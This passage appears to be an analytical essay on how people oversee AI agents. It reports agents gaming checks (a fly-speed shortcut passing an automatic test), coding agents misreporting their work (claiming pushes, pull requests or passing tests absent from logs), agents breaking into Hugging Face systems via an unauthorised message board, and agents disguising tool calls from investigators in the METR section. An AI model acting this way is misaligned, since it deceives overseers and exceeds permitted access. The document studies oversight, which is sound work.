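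One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Its figures fell within the accepted range, so it passed the automatic check. The team found only by reviewing its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

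An overseer who wanted only the average might not care about the shortcut, but a scientist has to, because the same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer for other flies and because the published paper would describe a method nobody had used. A display that showed only the answer and evidence of its accuracy would have hidden the problem. Even a short account of the method might have revealed it, if the account was true.

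In the monitoring example, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo first checked a graph of the front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong. He can do this check in seconds without a trace.

Some errors don't show in the graph, however. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the program reports no error, but each label describes the wrong moment. A quick look catches errors that spoil the overall shape, much as the Trace2Flow graph mostly helped with errors that changed the shape of the workflow.

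Both checks happened after the agent had done the work, although Passi and Singh present the graph as an example of real-time monitoring. The team runs its agents under fixed conditions and examines the records afterwards rather than watching continuously, so this case is better evidence about choosing what to check than about supervising an agent as it works.

The team disagreed about how much of the method to write into the request. Detailed instructions leave less room for shortcuts like the single fly, but Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into a test meant to show what the agent could do alone. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but used more tokens. Overseers outside a laboratory have a similar choice between writing more instructions beforehand and checking more afterwards.

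Checking everything afterwards takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a run in which Magentic-One's five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them takes half an hour at 240 words a minute.

Passi and Singh argue from such cases that a person who lacks the time, knowledge or authority to intervene isn't supervising the agent, even if the software has a pause button. When something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for decisions made by whoever built or installed the system. They want builders to provide usable records and employers to give overseers time and authority. Their argument about blame is persuasive, but the fieldwork doesn't test whether these remedies would lead people to catch more errors. Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews and took part in the interviews with builders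 of multi-agent systems, so agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had done them.

### When the agent writes the summary

Many developers begin their review with the agent's closing message. The comparison of such messages with recorded tool calls by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew on a public collection of 5,851 programming sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounted for 83 per cent of the sessions. The researchers reduced each session's plan, recorded actions and report to sequences of six kinds of action, such as reading a file, writing to one or running a command. They then measured how far the agent departed from its plan:

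divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Here P is the plan, L is the log of actions, and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both, in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests, but its logged actions are reading two files and changing one. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is 1/3.

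Of the sessions that had a log, 2,646 had a recoverable plan. On average, the agents left 27.7 per cent of the planned steps undone. This is not necessarily bad, since an agent should change its plan when it learns something new. Developers were also no more likely to correct the code later when the agent had departed further from its plan.

The researchers did not count how often agents dropped a step without saying so, but their figures suggest that it is common. They found 1,075 statements about something the agent had not done in more than 5,000 reports, so at least about four in five reports contained no such statement. A developer who reads only the plan and the final report is therefore unlikely to learn what happened to a missing step.

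To find out whether reports follow the plan or the actions, the researchers used a second measure:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

If an agent reports that it changed a file and ran the tests, and both claims match its plan but only one matches the log, its repair score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The median score across all sessions was zero, and 38.7 per cent of sessions had a positive score. The score rose strongly with divergence, which the researchers take as evidence that reports drift towards abandoned plans.

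Part of that relationship follows from the definitions. If the agent carried out the whole plan in order, every sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be above zero. The more the agent departs from the plan, the higher repair can go. A fairer test would pair each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and measure how much of the correlation remained. The six kinds of action are also too broad to catch some false reports. In the session whose report wrongly said that all tests had passed, the agent's commands had only searched the test files, but searches and tests both count as running a command.

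Comparing claims with logs gives clearer examples. One agent reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. Another announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code) that it had not created. A person who checked 99 claims found support in the log for 36. This doesn't indicate how many claims are true in general, because the researchers sampled from each type of verdict a language model had given, including the doubtful ones. The model had accepted 66 of the 99, and the researchers sensibly decided not to base conclusions on its verdicts.

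A reader who sees only the summary can't tell from its brevity that something went wrong. In sessions where developers later changed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. Claims about results, such as "all tests pass", deserve the most suspicion, because readers most want to know the results and the log often contains no action that could have established them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that displays should mark such claims, which would be a modest addition to a summary and probably more useful than making it longer.

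### Complaints about missing file names

Some developers objected when Claude Code stopped showing the names of the files it was reading, because the names had given them an easy way to check on the agent. Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, a digest of press coverage, reports that the names helped them spot security problems, see whether the agent had the right material, review earlier work and stop a mistaken action before it wasted tokens. Anthropic's lead for Claude Code defended the change as a simplification that let people concentrate on code changes and the output of commands. Tessl, a company that makes software for managing agents' skills, reported that one developer built an open-source tool to bring the details back.

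Cursor, a competing product, drew a similar complaint around the new year. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a user reported that the agent's steps now showed only "Read". A reply confirmed that the filename disappeared once the agent finished reading the file.

These complaints can be compatible with the interviews, in which developers said they hardly watched their agents. A file name takes a fraction of a second to read, and a programmer who knows the project can recognise a wrong one at once. By the earlier inequality, even a small chance of catching an error justifies spending so little time. Hiding the names behind a keystroke makes each check much slower, because the developer has to stop, open the record and find the place.

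People who are content with a change rarely write about it, so we can't tell from the complaints how many users relied on the file names, and nobody published a count of errors caught before and after the update. Anthropic's developers may be right that most people focus on the code changes. The file names were most useful to people who already knew which files the agent should be reading, and a single default has to serve both them and everyone else.

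### Reading 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a security test, about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, too many for investigators to skim. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders tried to understand this record. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

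Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144. The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual runs, which included the original reasoning text. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

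The agents sorted the messages into categories, and the investigators charted how the mix changed over time. Where the sorting was too unreliable to separate two kinds of activity, the investigators merged the two. They answered some questions by sampling. For example, to estimate how far one agent's instructions had spread, they picked 30 runs at random and found that the instructions had reached nine of them, directly or indirectly. By the usual formula for a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent. That range is wide, but readers can see how uncertain the estimate is, which is harder with an AI agent's summary of a thousand transcripts.

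Reading at this scale also led to a basic misunderstanding. "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. The agents had chosen their own names, and nobody had given the investigators a list.

The record was incomplete as well. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their second draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of transcripts, though a small part of the agents' communication was still missing. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made a tool call appear to run a different command from the one it ran, so the investigators had to check even the records of tool calls, which are normally the most reliable part of a trace.

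The public sees even less. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish no more than 30, so the rest are paraphrased or left out. According to METR, OpenAI's other redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.
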